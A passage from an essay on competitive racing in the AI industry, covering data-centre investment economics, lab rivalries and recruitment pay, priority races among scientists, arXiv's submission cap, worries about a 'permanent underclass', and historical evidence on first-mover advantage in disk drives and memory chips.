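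The argument can be sound for a single company. Suppose an extra data centre costs $10 billion. If enough customers come, the company earns $16 billion from it, a gain of $6 billion. If they don't, it uses the equipment for its own search engine and advertising and recovers $7 billion, a loss of $3 billion. If the possible gain is *G* and the possible loss is *L*, building pays on average when the chance of success is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). Here that is 3/9, or one in three, so the data centre can be worth building even if the company thinks enough customers probably won't come.

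Now suppose five companies each build a data centre, but the market has room for only two. Each has a 40% chance of finding customers. The three that fail all have spare equipment at the same time, so they can't rent it out. Each recovers only $2 billion and loses $8 billion. The expected result for each of the five companies is 0.4 × $6 billion − 0.6 × $8 billion, a loss of $2.4 billion, or $12 billion for the five together. A company that still counted on recovering $7 billion if it failed would expect to gain $0.6 billion, so it would build.

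A company that saw the surplus coming might build anyway. Suppose that staying out would cost it $5 billion of existing profit, because customers of its other products would move to rivals with better AI. It would then lose less by building, at an expected loss of $2.4 billion. Like the incumbent in Gilbert and Newbery's model, the company can't keep its old profits by doing nothing. Each of the five can therefore be right to build, although they would make more money if none of them did. Customers might be better off if they all build, since a surplus of data centres makes computing cheap.

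In November 2025, Pichai told the BBC that the AI boom had "elements of irrationality" and that no company, including Alphabet, would be immune if the boom collapsed.

Demand has so far kept up with construction. Epoch AI reports an estimate by Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for AI output grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it grows three- to fourfold. Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* reports that Microsoft had $80 billion of cloud orders that it couldn't fill for lack of electricity. With shortages like these, a company that builds more data centres will probably find customers for them.

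The case for a surplus is based on revenue. Dubach cites a calculation by David Cahn, of the investment firm Sequoia, that AI would need to bring in $600 billion a year to justify what companies had spent on it, when it brought in $50 billion to $100 billion. Those revenue figures are out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI alone had a combined run rate of about $130 billion in autumn 2026. But the revenue needed has also risen, because capital spending nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026.

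Some of today's demand also depends on prices that don't cover costs. OpenAI spends more than two dollars for each dollar it earns, and investors cover the difference. If it charged enough to break even, its customers would presumably buy less. So the shortage is good evidence that companies can fill new data centres at current prices, but weaker evidence that they will earn back what the centres cost.

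### What the fall in AI shares changed

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. AI shares first fell in mid-September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the heads of rival labs called for slower development (Martin, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). They fell again in late October, when the large technology companies reported enormous spending without clear returns. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026), and an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026).

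Shareholders had reacted badly both to talk of slowing down and to spending that had not yet paid off. A company can satisfy them on both counts only by earning more from its models soon. The fall in share prices also did not reduce what the labs owed under their compute contracts.

Anthropic had little trouble raising money in these conditions. Two days before its shares began trading, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78, but the company sold them at $83. The shares then rose on a day when American share indexes reached seven-month lows. Anthropic already had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, almost all the money it had ever raised, so it could probably have waited for a better market.

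OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that safety concerns would delay its sale of shares. It has an operating loss of about $11 billion a quarter, so it needs investors' confidence more than Anthropic does, and a successful new model is the most obvious way to get it. The fall in share prices has therefore probably increased the pressure on labs that are behind or losing money, while the lab that looks strongest can still raise as much as it wants.

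A deeper fall could slow the race instead. If investors and lenders refused to provide more money, companies would have to build fewer data centres. There is little sign of this yet. Oracle went ahead with a plan to raise $20 billion in November despite doubts about its finances, and forecasts shown by Vanguard have capital expenditure rising to about $1.1 trillion in 2027. The same forecasts have it staying near that level until 2030, so analysts do not expect spending to keep growing at its present rate.

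### Emergencies and internal targets

Money doesn't fully explain how companies react when a rival pulls ahead. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within three weeks *The New York Times* reported that managers at Google had declared a "code red". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved teams to AI products. Google's researchers had invented much of the technology behind ChatGPT, but the company had been slow to turn it into a product. It hurriedly announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. Two months later Alphabet merged its two main AI research groups.

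Three years later, in December 2025, Altman declared a code red of his own after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on many tests. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to postpone other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, about ten days later. Training a model takes months, so the code red can at most have brought that release forward. ChatGPT began to show advertisements only two months later, in February 2026.

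In both cases the company under pressure was doing well by most measures. Google's search business was still very profitable in 2022, and ChatGPT had far more users than Gemini in 2025. Managers were reacting to their position relative to a rival. Neither effort settled the contest. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, recalls that Google recovered so well from its slow start that some people worried it was pulling away, but then it fell behind again in 2026.

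Companies also seem to time their announcements to compete for attention. In February 2024, OpenAI showed its video model Sora on the same day that Google announced Gemini 1.5. Three months later, OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. Either date could be a coincidence, but announcing first can make a rival's announcement look less impressive, so a lab with a nearly finished model has a reason not to wait.

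A company can make a rival's model its target. In 2023 messages disclosed in a copyright case against Meta, a senior manager there told colleagues that their goal had to be GPT-4 and that they needed to "win this race". High public rankings can also become a goal in themselves. In April 2025 Meta came second on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, with a version of Llama 4 specially tuned for conversation. The version it released ranked far lower.

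AI companies race partly to recruit and keep researchers. Researchers generally want to work with the best models and plenty of compute, so a lab that looks weak may lose the people it needs to catch up. After Llama 4 disappointed users, Zuckerberg set up a new research group and hired researchers from rival labs for exceptionally high pay. A lab may therefore release a model partly to impress its own staff and the people it hopes to hire.

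### The belief that the careful should lead

Several labs began because their founders did not trust whoever was ahead. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop advanced AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others that December. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, with a stronger emphasis on safety. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, started xAI in 2023.

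OpenAI argued in its 2018 charter that it must be at the cutting edge itself to influence how AI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. Similarly, Anthropic (2026) describes its work as research and products that "put safety at the frontier". A lab with frontier models can study dangers that don't appear in weaker ones. It may also have more influence over governments and competitors. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to Martin. An academic with the same opinion would probably not have had that response, although the other labs gave up nothing by agreeing in public.

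Even a careful new lab adds a competitor. In Lee and Wilde's model, a third company makes the other two spend faster, and the discovery comes sooner. A careful newcomer therefore has to make the outcome safe enough to make up for the time everyone loses. Anyone who thinks they are more responsible than their rivals can also use this argument for joining the race, and if every lab accepts it, none will let another lead.

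OpenAI tried to address the pressure to race in its charter. It promised that if another project with good values and a concern for safety came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. The charter left OpenAI to judge when that had happened, and in late 2026 the company was still competing with Anthropic for first place.

The mission is also hard to separate from the business. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan built around recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He says the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this, and that it would not slow down alone. Karpf (2026) accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's worries about AI are genuine, but argues that they come second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough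 to delay the sale of shares. Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom" and make the risks of AI worse.

Anthropic's legal structure makes it hard for shareholders to force the company to move faster. It is a public benefit corporation, so it has to weigh their financial interests against its purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust has the power to choose most of the board. But as long as Anthropic needs to sell more shares or borrow money to meet its compute commitments, it has to care what investors think of its next model.

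### Companies that compete on something else

Siegler reports that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon both said in 2026 that they were content to let others build the best models. They want to direct each customer's request to whichever model suits it, and to use their own models where those are cheaper. Both companies own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic and sell them compute, so they make money whichever of the two is ahead. Siegler suspects that this attitude comes easily to companies that are behind anyway, and notes that both still have teams trying to catch up.

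Apple relies on distribution, with more than two billion devices in use. In January 2026 it agreed to base the next version of Siri on Google's Gemini instead of waiting for a frontier model of its own. The Chinese developers compete on price and openness. They let anyone download many of their models. The Straits Times lists cheap models, many of them Chinese, among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

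Even OpenAI doesn't rely on quality alone, as its price cuts and advertisements show. Its sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter and now bring in more than half of its revenue, but the price cuts make it impossible to tell how much of that growth came from better models. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple can let others lead because they have other profitable businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have little to sell except their models, so they would lose much more by falling behind.

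## What pushes individuals to race?

People race for their own reasons as well as their employers'. Scientists competed for credit long before AI companies offered them shares. Economists have measured how much scientists lose by coming second.

### Credit for coming first

In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists fight so bitterly over who made a discovery first because, once it is public and anyone can use it, other people's recognition is all the discoverer still owns. A scientist who finds the same thing later has little claim to that recognition, because science rewards originality. Merton didn't think vanity was the main cause of these disputes, since friends and colleagues with little to gain often fought on a discoverer's behalf.

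Sharing the credit would be difficult anyway. As Partha Dasgupta and Paul David pointed out in 1994, a team that publishes second can't prove it would have succeeded without reading the first team's paper.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how unequal the rewards are. They studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Two teams that study the same protein are looking for the same shape, and journals require both to upload their results to the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps them secret for two to six months, until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore identify teams that had both finished before either saw the other's result. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

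In one case, a team at the University of California, Irvine uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013, and a team in Leiden uploaded nearly the same structure a week later. Irvine published in *Science* and Leiden in a much less prominent journal. Over the next five years, other papers cited Irvine's work 52 times and Leiden's 39 times.

On average, the losing paper received 21% fewer citations, or 44% of the pair's total. That is far from the winner-take-all prize that most race models assume. Most of the gap came from journals' preference for novelty, since papers in the same journal differed by only 4%. The losing scientists' later papers also received fewer citations, 34% fewer for novices and 16% fewer for veterans. Hill and Stein found that a team's experience and reputation were poor predictors of who would win, which makes it less likely that the winners were simply better scientists.

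Reputation affected the reward. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one received 65% of the citations, while an obscure lab that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen:

| | Scientists' estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rival publishing first after submission | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing the paper | 67% | 85% |
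| Citations lost | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the first and last rows gives an expected loss of about 16% of citations using the scientists' estimates and about 0.6% using the actual figures. The scientists overestimated the expected loss by a factor of about 25. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not".

### Rushed work on the best problems

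Fear of losing a race affects how scientists work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) rates a protein as more promising if its known features, such as the organism it came from, predict more citations. Proteins near the top of this scale were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those near the bottom. Teams also finished them two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took nearly two years, and the resulting structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size takes a structure from the middle of the range to about the bottom quarter.

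The drop in quality changed little when Hill and Stein allowed for the size and complexity of promising proteins, which might make them harder to study. The same researchers also did worse work on promising proteins than on their other projects. Hill and Stein found that quality fell less as a protein's promise rose among publicly funded groups whose job was to map many different proteins. These groups published only about 20% of their structures in journals, so they had less reason to race. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who imagined more competition planned to work faster and run fewer checks.

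Later teams usually corrected the poor structures, but most corrections needed a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeated experiments, at $120,000 each, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

### A flood of papers

AI researchers reveal their results much earlier than structural biologists do. They usually post papers on arXiv, a free online repository, before peer review. The public posting date shows who was first, so rivals are less likely to claim priority while a journal considers a finished paper. But this also gives researchers more reason to post a paper as soon as it looks presentable. Coming second may also hurt them less than it hurts structural biologists, because two papers on the same AI technique rarely have identical results.

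Submissions to arXiv rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The doubling time was about seven and a half years over the first period and about two years over the second. Submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years (Avasthi, 2026).

Boboris attributes much of the recent growth to AI tools, which make parts of research faster and easier, so this growth doesn't prove that scientists compete harder than before. But a researcher whose work takes half as long could work fewer hours, and competition gives them a good reason to write a second paper instead. If everyone does so, nobody's publication list improves relative to anyone else's.

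From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Thomas Dietterich, chair of its editorial council, told Gault (2026) that a small share of authors took up too much of the volunteer moderators' time with poor papers. Earlier measures included one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-written work.

Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They grew 4% from September, while average growth over the previous two years was just under 3% a month. One month is too little to judge the policy, but the effect may be small because few researchers write more than 24 papers a year. Co-authors can also take turns submitting, since the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, as the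 astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) pointed out.

Avasthi objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the time volunteers can spare, when AI lets one person get from question to result in days. This objection would matter more if the cap limited total submissions, but it mainly restrains the people who submit most, including any who have enough good results to exceed it.

### What labs pay

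Labs keep many of their best results secret, so their researchers often can't compete for public credit, but they can compete for money. While Meta was recruiting for its new research group in the summer of 2025, Altman said it was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. 宁明亮Seerning (2026) reports in 虎嗅网 that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed the offers and called them cheap compared with the value such people create. The article also reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

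Pay on this scale can make sense. If a lab is about to spend $5 billion on training and a researcher finds a way to get the same result with 2% less compute, the lab saves $100 million. The researcher earns more because the lab has more at stake, just as a lawyer in Rosen's model earns more when the client does. Seerning adds that employers also bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person, which applies Gilbert and Newbery's argument about patents to hiring.

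High pay did not give Meta a bigger research staff. Seerning cites People in AI figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The new hires may have been better, so the money wasn't necessarily wasted. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, and its researchers' median tenure was only 0.8 years. Growth alone could explain this short tenure, because if a staff grows to two and a half times its size in a year, at least 60% of its members must have joined within that year.

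Average pay at the labs is also very high. OpenAI's British subsidiary had 110 employees in 2025 and paid them £87.3 million in wages and about £168 million in shares, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026). That is an average of £2.3 million each, up from £1.1 million a year earlier. A typical employee probably gets less than the average, because researchers get the most, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026). Anthropic's staff costs are more than $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026).

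Smaller companies can't match this. In the autumn of 2026, the startup Serval offered engineers a $30,000 signing bonus and a $10,000 holiday, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026).

### Wealth that depends on the employer's position

Companies usually hand over shares gradually, often over four years, which is called vesting. Suppose an engineer joins a lab and is granted shares worth $4 million at today's price, with a quarter vesting each year. After the first year, the lab releases an excellent model and the company's value triples. The engineer now expects $3 million a year instead of $1 million, and would give up $9 million by leaving. If the lab had fallen behind and lost half its value, the engineer would give up only $1.5 million. Rivals can therefore hire employees away from a struggling lab, and gain their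 knowledge, for much less money than it would take to hire them from a successful one.

It is less clear that shares make people work harder. An employee who owns 0.01% of a company and adds $10 million to its value by working every evening for a year gains $1,000. A research director who owns 0.5% and makes a decision worth $10 billion gains $50 million. For most employees, shares are mainly a reason to stay and to want the company to win. Some employees have signed a public statement on pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI development, even though slower progress could cost them money.

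Shares in an unlisted company are also hard to sell. As Seerning explains, their paper value depends on what investors agree to pay in the next funding round, and employees get no cash until somebody buys their shares. OpenAI has postponed going public, so its employees have a personal interest in the next model impressing investors.

Some employees miss out even when a buyer appears. In July 2025 Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a coding startup, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Most of the staff were not hired and were unsure what their shares were worth until Cognition, another startup, bought the rest of the company a few days later.

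### Long hours and a closing window

Three weeks after that purchase, Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, offered the former Windsurf employees a payout if they didn't want to work more than 80 hours a week. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had told staff in February 2025 that 60 hours a week was "the sweet spot of productivity", according to *The New York Times*. Some startups in San Francisco advertised a "996" schedule, a term from the Chinese technology industry for working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week.

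Long hours are more attractive to people who believe time is short. Someone who expects to earn $1 million a year for 30 years gives up about 3% of their lifetime earnings by taking a year off. If they think AI will do their job in three years, the same year off costs them a third. Researchers who care more about influence than money can reason similarly, because they may have only a few years in which their ideas can still affect how AI turns out. People who are wrong about the deadline may lose their health or friends for nothing.

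Long hours may not produce much more work. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014), the economist John Pencavel found that the output of British munitions workers in the First World War rose in proportion to their hours up to about 49 a week, and then more slowly. They produced little more in 70 hours than in 56. Research is very different from factory work, but tired researchers also make mistakes, and an error in a large training run can waste millions of dollars.

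People may work long hours even if the extra time is unproductive, because employers take it as a sign of commitment. Renée Landers, James Rebitzer and Lowell Taylor found this in a 1996 study of American law firms, *Rat Race Redux*. Many young lawyers wanted shorter hours but feared that partners would think them less dedicated if they alone cut back.

### The "permanent underclass"

In 2025 people in the technology industry began to talk, half jokingly, about escaping the "permanent underclass". They meant that AI would soon do most work, and anyone who wasn't rich by then would never get another chance.

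The serious argument behind the phrase is about capital, such as machines, buildings and shares in companies. If a machine can do a job for $3 an hour, no employer needs to pay a person more than that for the same work. As compute gets cheaper, that limit on wages falls, and income goes to whoever owns the machines. Someone with $1 million who earns and reinvests 10% a year will have $6.7 million after 20 years, while someone with no savings and no wage has nothing to invest.

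In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that more machines used to make workers more productive and raise their wages, so the owners of capital could not take an ever larger share of income. If machines can replace workers entirely, that limit disappears. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing in that case unless governments tax capital heavily.

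One reply is that some work may always need people. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled an economy in which machines take over increasingly complex tasks. Wages can keep rising as long as enough tasks remain for people, because those tasks limit total output and so become more valuable, but wages collapse if machines can do every task. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI will do nearly all work or all of it, including jobs where customers prefer a human.

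An underclass would also be permanent only if governments let it be. If AI made the economy ten times larger, a government could give everyone half of today's average income by sharing out 5% of output equally. But workers might struggle to win such a policy. They have often won concessions by threatening to strike, and that threat means little if nobody needs their work.

Even someone who accepts the whole argument has more reason to save than to join a lab. If AI makes the economy grow fast enough to wipe out wages within a decade, ordinary investments may grow quickly too. For example, $20,000 growing at 30% a year would become about $276,000 in ten years. If growth is slower, people probably have more years to earn and save. This helps little if people can't save, or if most of the profits go to companies whose shares the public can't buy. But a researcher with nearly all their wealth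 in one lab's shares also takes a large risk, because that lab could lose the race.

### Does it pay to adopt AI early?

Most people can't work at an AI lab, but they can try to get ahead by using AI before others do. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied about 5,000 customer service agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained much more, while the best gained little. Such a tool shrinks a lead that experienced workers took months to build. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

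Where the work requires more judgement, AI can favour people who are already ahead. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024) gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, but those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Both groups received similar advice, so the difference probably came from which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out.

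Neither study followed people long enough to show whether early users stay ahead. The best evidence on pay comes from *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025), which linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average but had no detectable effect on their earnings up to 2024. Today's AI agents can do far more than the chatbots of that time, so the gains may now be larger.

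Competition can also erase a large gain. Suppose a freelance programmer charges $1,000 for a job that takes ten hours, and AI cuts it to five. The programmer's income rises from $100 to $200 an hour. Once other programmers use the same tool, customers can get the job done for $500, and everyone is back to $100 an hour. An early adopter who did 300 such jobs in the first year would have made an extra $150,000, and could keep that money and any loyal customers. Skill in using AI may not stay valuable. In 2023 Anthropic advertised a job writing instructions for AI models, then called prompt engineering, with a salary of up to $335,000. Within two years few companies were hiring for that job title, because newer models worked well with less careful instructions and many other employees had learned to write them.

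Startups face the same problem when a lab can add their product to its own. In October 2022 investors valued Jasper, which used OpenAI's models to write marketing text, at $1.5 billion. Six weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write similar text for free. Jasper cut jobs the following summer and turned towards large companies that wanted more than a text generator. In October 2023 OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users upload PDF files and ask questions about them. Several startups had been selling that feature as their main product.

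A startup can survive if it builds something around the model that customers would miss. Anysphere makes Cursor, a program for writing code, and at first relied entirely on other companies' models. Investors valued it at $29.3 billion in November 2025, although Anthropic and OpenAI were by then selling competing coding tools. Cursor also came after a similar product from Microsoft's GitHub, which had been selling a coding assistant since 2022.

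## Did early leads last in earlier fast-moving technologies?

Cursor is one of many products that did well after a pioneer, another company that sold that kind of product first. Most studies until the early 1990s missed many of the pioneers that failed, so they suggested that pioneers kept a large advantage for decades.

### Counting the failures

Much of the early evidence came from PIMS, a database in which companies described their own businesses. William Robinson and Claes Fornell used its figures for consumer goods in 1985 and found that pioneers had an average market share of 29%, compared with 17% for early followers and 12% for late entrants. A year later, Glen Urban and colleagues estimated from another database that the second brand to enter a market would sell 71% as much as the first, and the third 58% as much. *Advertising Age* had also reported that 19 of 25 brands that led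 their markets in 1923 still led them in 1983.

Companies that have closed don't answer surveys, so surveys can greatly overstate how well pioneers did, an error called survivorship bias. Suppose ten companies each open a new market. Five fail, and the other five each end up with 30% of their market. The average share for all ten is 15%, but a survey of the survivors gives 30%. The error grows if, in each market where the pioneer failed, the oldest remaining company has a 40% share and believes it came first. The survey average is then 35%, more than twice the true figure.

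Something like this probably happened with PIMS, in which 52% of businesses described themselves as pioneers, including several in the same market. To avoid the problem, *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) reconstructed the history of 50 product categories from 450 articles and 125 books, looking especially for accounts written when each market was new. In the 1960s, for example, *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as a pioneer of restaurant franchising with the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants, a description a modern reader would take to mean McDonald's.

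In 36 categories they could identify the first company to sell the product, and the results looked very different from the earlier ones:

| | Earlier studies | Golder and Tellis |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneers' average market share | About 30% | 10% |
| Pioneers that still led their market | Almost half | 11% |
| Pioneers that failed | Rarely counted | 47% |

The surviving pioneers had an average share of 19%, so leaving out the failures explains about half of the difference in market share. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to studies mistaking later entrants for pioneers. They count a pioneer as failed if it stopped selling the product under its original brand, so some of these companies may have made good money before that.

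Pioneers in the 16 product categories that began after the Second World War led for a median of five years. In durable goods such as video recorders and dishwashers, 67% of pioneers failed, compared with 28% in goods such as soap and soft drinks. Technology changes faster in durable goods, which probably explains the gap.

The categories were not a random sample, but the selection mostly favoured pioneers. One group consisted of markets with famous pioneers, and another came from the *Advertising Age* list of brands that led their markets from 1923 to 1983. Of the 12 markets on that list that Golder and Tellis could trace, only vegetable shortening was still led by its pioneer, Crisco. Most of the long-lasting leaders had overtaken an earlier brand.

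Companies that led when sales began to grow quickly did best. On average, they entered 13 years after the pioneer, or five years after it in the post-war categories. Only 8% failed, and 53% still led their markets. For example, Chux sold disposable nappies in 1950, but Pampers arrived in 1961 and came to dominate. Golder and Tellis credit such companies with a willingness to spend heavily on building the market.

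This comparison is unfair to pioneers, though, because they include companies that failed, while early leaders are by definition companies that succeeded. Judging whether entering five years late is worthwhile would also require counting the companies that did so and failed.

Market share is also different from profit, since a pioneer that has a market to itself for five years might earn enough to justify the effort even if it then disappears. However, UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* describes a 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen, which found that being first reduced long-term profits on average. Marvin Lieberman, who helped popularise the idea of first-mover advantage, told the magazine that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", although he thinks being first helps in some circumstances.

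### When the technology and the market move quickly

Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in *Harvard Business Review* in 2005 that a first mover's prospects depend on how quickly the technology improves and how quickly customers take it up. When the technology improves slowly, a later entrant has little chance to bring out a much better product. When the market grows slowly, the first mover has time to build factories, find distributors and add new versions before rivals reach the customers it has missed.

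| Technology | Market | Example | First mover's chance of a lasting lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | Vacuum cleaners | Best |
| Slow | Fast | Personal stereos | Good, if it can produce and advertise on a large scale |
| Fast | Slow | Digital cameras | Poor, because it pays for years of research before many people buy |
| Fast | Fast | Personal computers | Worst, though it may do well for a short time |

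Hoover began selling vacuum cleaners in 1908 and had decades to establish its name. Sony showed a camera without film in 1981, but most people didn't buy digital cameras until around 2000, when Canon, Kodak and others had good ones too. MITS started the personal computer market in 1975, and IBM took the lead after entering in 1981.

Some of the companies usually cited as success stories were early but not first. Sony's Walkman made personal stereos popular, but Golder and Tellis found that Panasonic had sold one nine years earlier. The theory may therefore better explain how a company keeps a lead than whether the first company gets one.

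Later evidence mostly supports the part about technology. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* examines 36 product categories and finds that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. They also did worse where customers cared most about quality, and better where customers wanted variety. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a 2016 study of European mobile phone companies found that the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

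### Disk drives: do followers try harder?

Hard disk drives improved exponentially for decades. *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry* (Wu, 2011) shows that the average capacity of desktop drives grew from 14 gigabytes in early 2000 to 792 gigabytes in late 2010, while the average price of a drive fell from $94 to $46. Capacity therefore doubled about every 22 months, and the price of a gigabyte fell from $6.71 to about 6 cents.

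The disk drive industry suits a test of whether leaders or followers innovate more, because a drive's quality is easy to measure. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that companies behind the leader innovated more, even after he allowed for differences in technological opportunity and access to finance. This fits Reinganum's model, in which the newcomer tries harder than the incumbent.

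Followers might also innovate more because copying an improvement is easier than inventing one. But the pattern was weaker among companies that made drives for their own computers, which had less reason to care about a rival's drives. Copying was presumably just as easy for them, so the difference suggests that competition for customers was at least part of the cause.

Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the hard disk drive industry from 1981 to 1998, when it moved to physically smaller drives that required a new design. Established companies were slower than newcomers to sell the smaller drives, even though they had lower costs and, consistent with Gilbert and Newbery's argument, good reason to pre-empt the newcomers. Igami estimated that at least 51% of the delay came from their reluctance to take sales away from their own older drives, which is the effect Arrow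 described.

In Wu's data for 2005 to 2010, by contrast, companies that were already ahead improved more. Those with above-median capacity in desktop drives added an average of 124 gigabytes a quarter to their largest drive, while the others added 99. This is weak evidence against Lerner's finding, because results varied widely and a company with larger drives adds more gigabytes for the same percentage improvement.

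Many followers still lose even if they try harder. The number of disk-drive makers fell from ten to three in about a decade, and industry experts told Wu that the companies that left had been behind in technology. One was IBM, which had invented the disk drive in the 1950s and sold the business to Hitachi because its costs were too high. Companies that were slightly behind could catch up, but having invented the disk drive didn't protect IBM when it stayed behind.

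### Memory chips: how much does experience help?

If experience lowers costs, it should help whoever starts first stay ahead. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured this effect in DRAM, the main working memory of computers. They followed 32 companies from 1974 to 1992, through seven generations of chips that each held four times as much data as the last. When a factory starts on a new generation, up to 90% of its chips may be faulty, but with experience it can reduce that to less than 10%.

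Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs, so they worked them out from prices and market shares. In their model, competing companies sell identical chips at the same price, so a company with a larger share must have lower costs. They assumed that a 1% rise in price reduces demand by 1.8%, which makes a company's cost per chip equal to the price × (1 − *s*/1.8), where *s* is its market share. At a price of $10, a company with 18% of the market has a cost of $9, and a company with 36% has a cost of $8. (This is the cost of one more chip, minus what the company will save later from the experience of making it.)

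Costs fell by about 20% each time a company's experience doubled. But a company also learned from its rivals, and a chip made by a rival taught it about a third as much as one of its own. Spillovers of this size remove most of a leader's advantage. Suppose the industry has made 100 million chips, 30 million of them by the leader and 10 million by a follower. If companies learned only from their own work, the leader would have three times the follower's experience and 30% lower costs. If each rival's chip counts for 0.3 of a company's own, the calculation is:

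| | Own chips | Rivals' chips × 0.3 | Total experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 30 million | 21 million | 51 million |
| Follower | 10 million | 27 million | 37 million |

The leader now has only 1.4 times the follower's experience, and its costs are about 10% lower. Knowledge also spread between countries as easily as within them. There was no sign in the data that Japanese companies learned faster, although many Americans believed at the time that they did.

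The remaining advantage rarely lasted beyond one generation. Experience with the previous chip helped substantially in only two cases, the moves from the 4K chip to the 16K and from the 256K to the 1M, and hardly mattered in the other five. Seven companies entered the business with the 64K generation, and five left. A generation lasted only three to five years, so a company that came first in one soon had to win again.

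The 20% figure is less certain than it looks, because experience and time increase together. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time as well as with output, the average changed little, but the estimate for 1M chips fell from 18% to 1%. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* reports smaller learning effects after allowing for companies that make several generations at once. It also finds that experience helps most when a chip is new.

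Individual companies have both lost and kept leads in memory chips. Intel sold the first commercially successful DRAM chip in 1970 and stopped making them in 1985, after Japanese rivals overtook it. Samsung, which entered with the 64K chip, became the largest producer around 1992 and kept that position for about three decades. Irwin and Klenow's data end just as Samsung's long lead began. If experience didn't carry over from one generation of chips to the next, Samsung probably stayed ahead for other reasons, such as its willingness to keep investing in expensive new factories when prices were low.

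### Why a leading country may ignore a better technology

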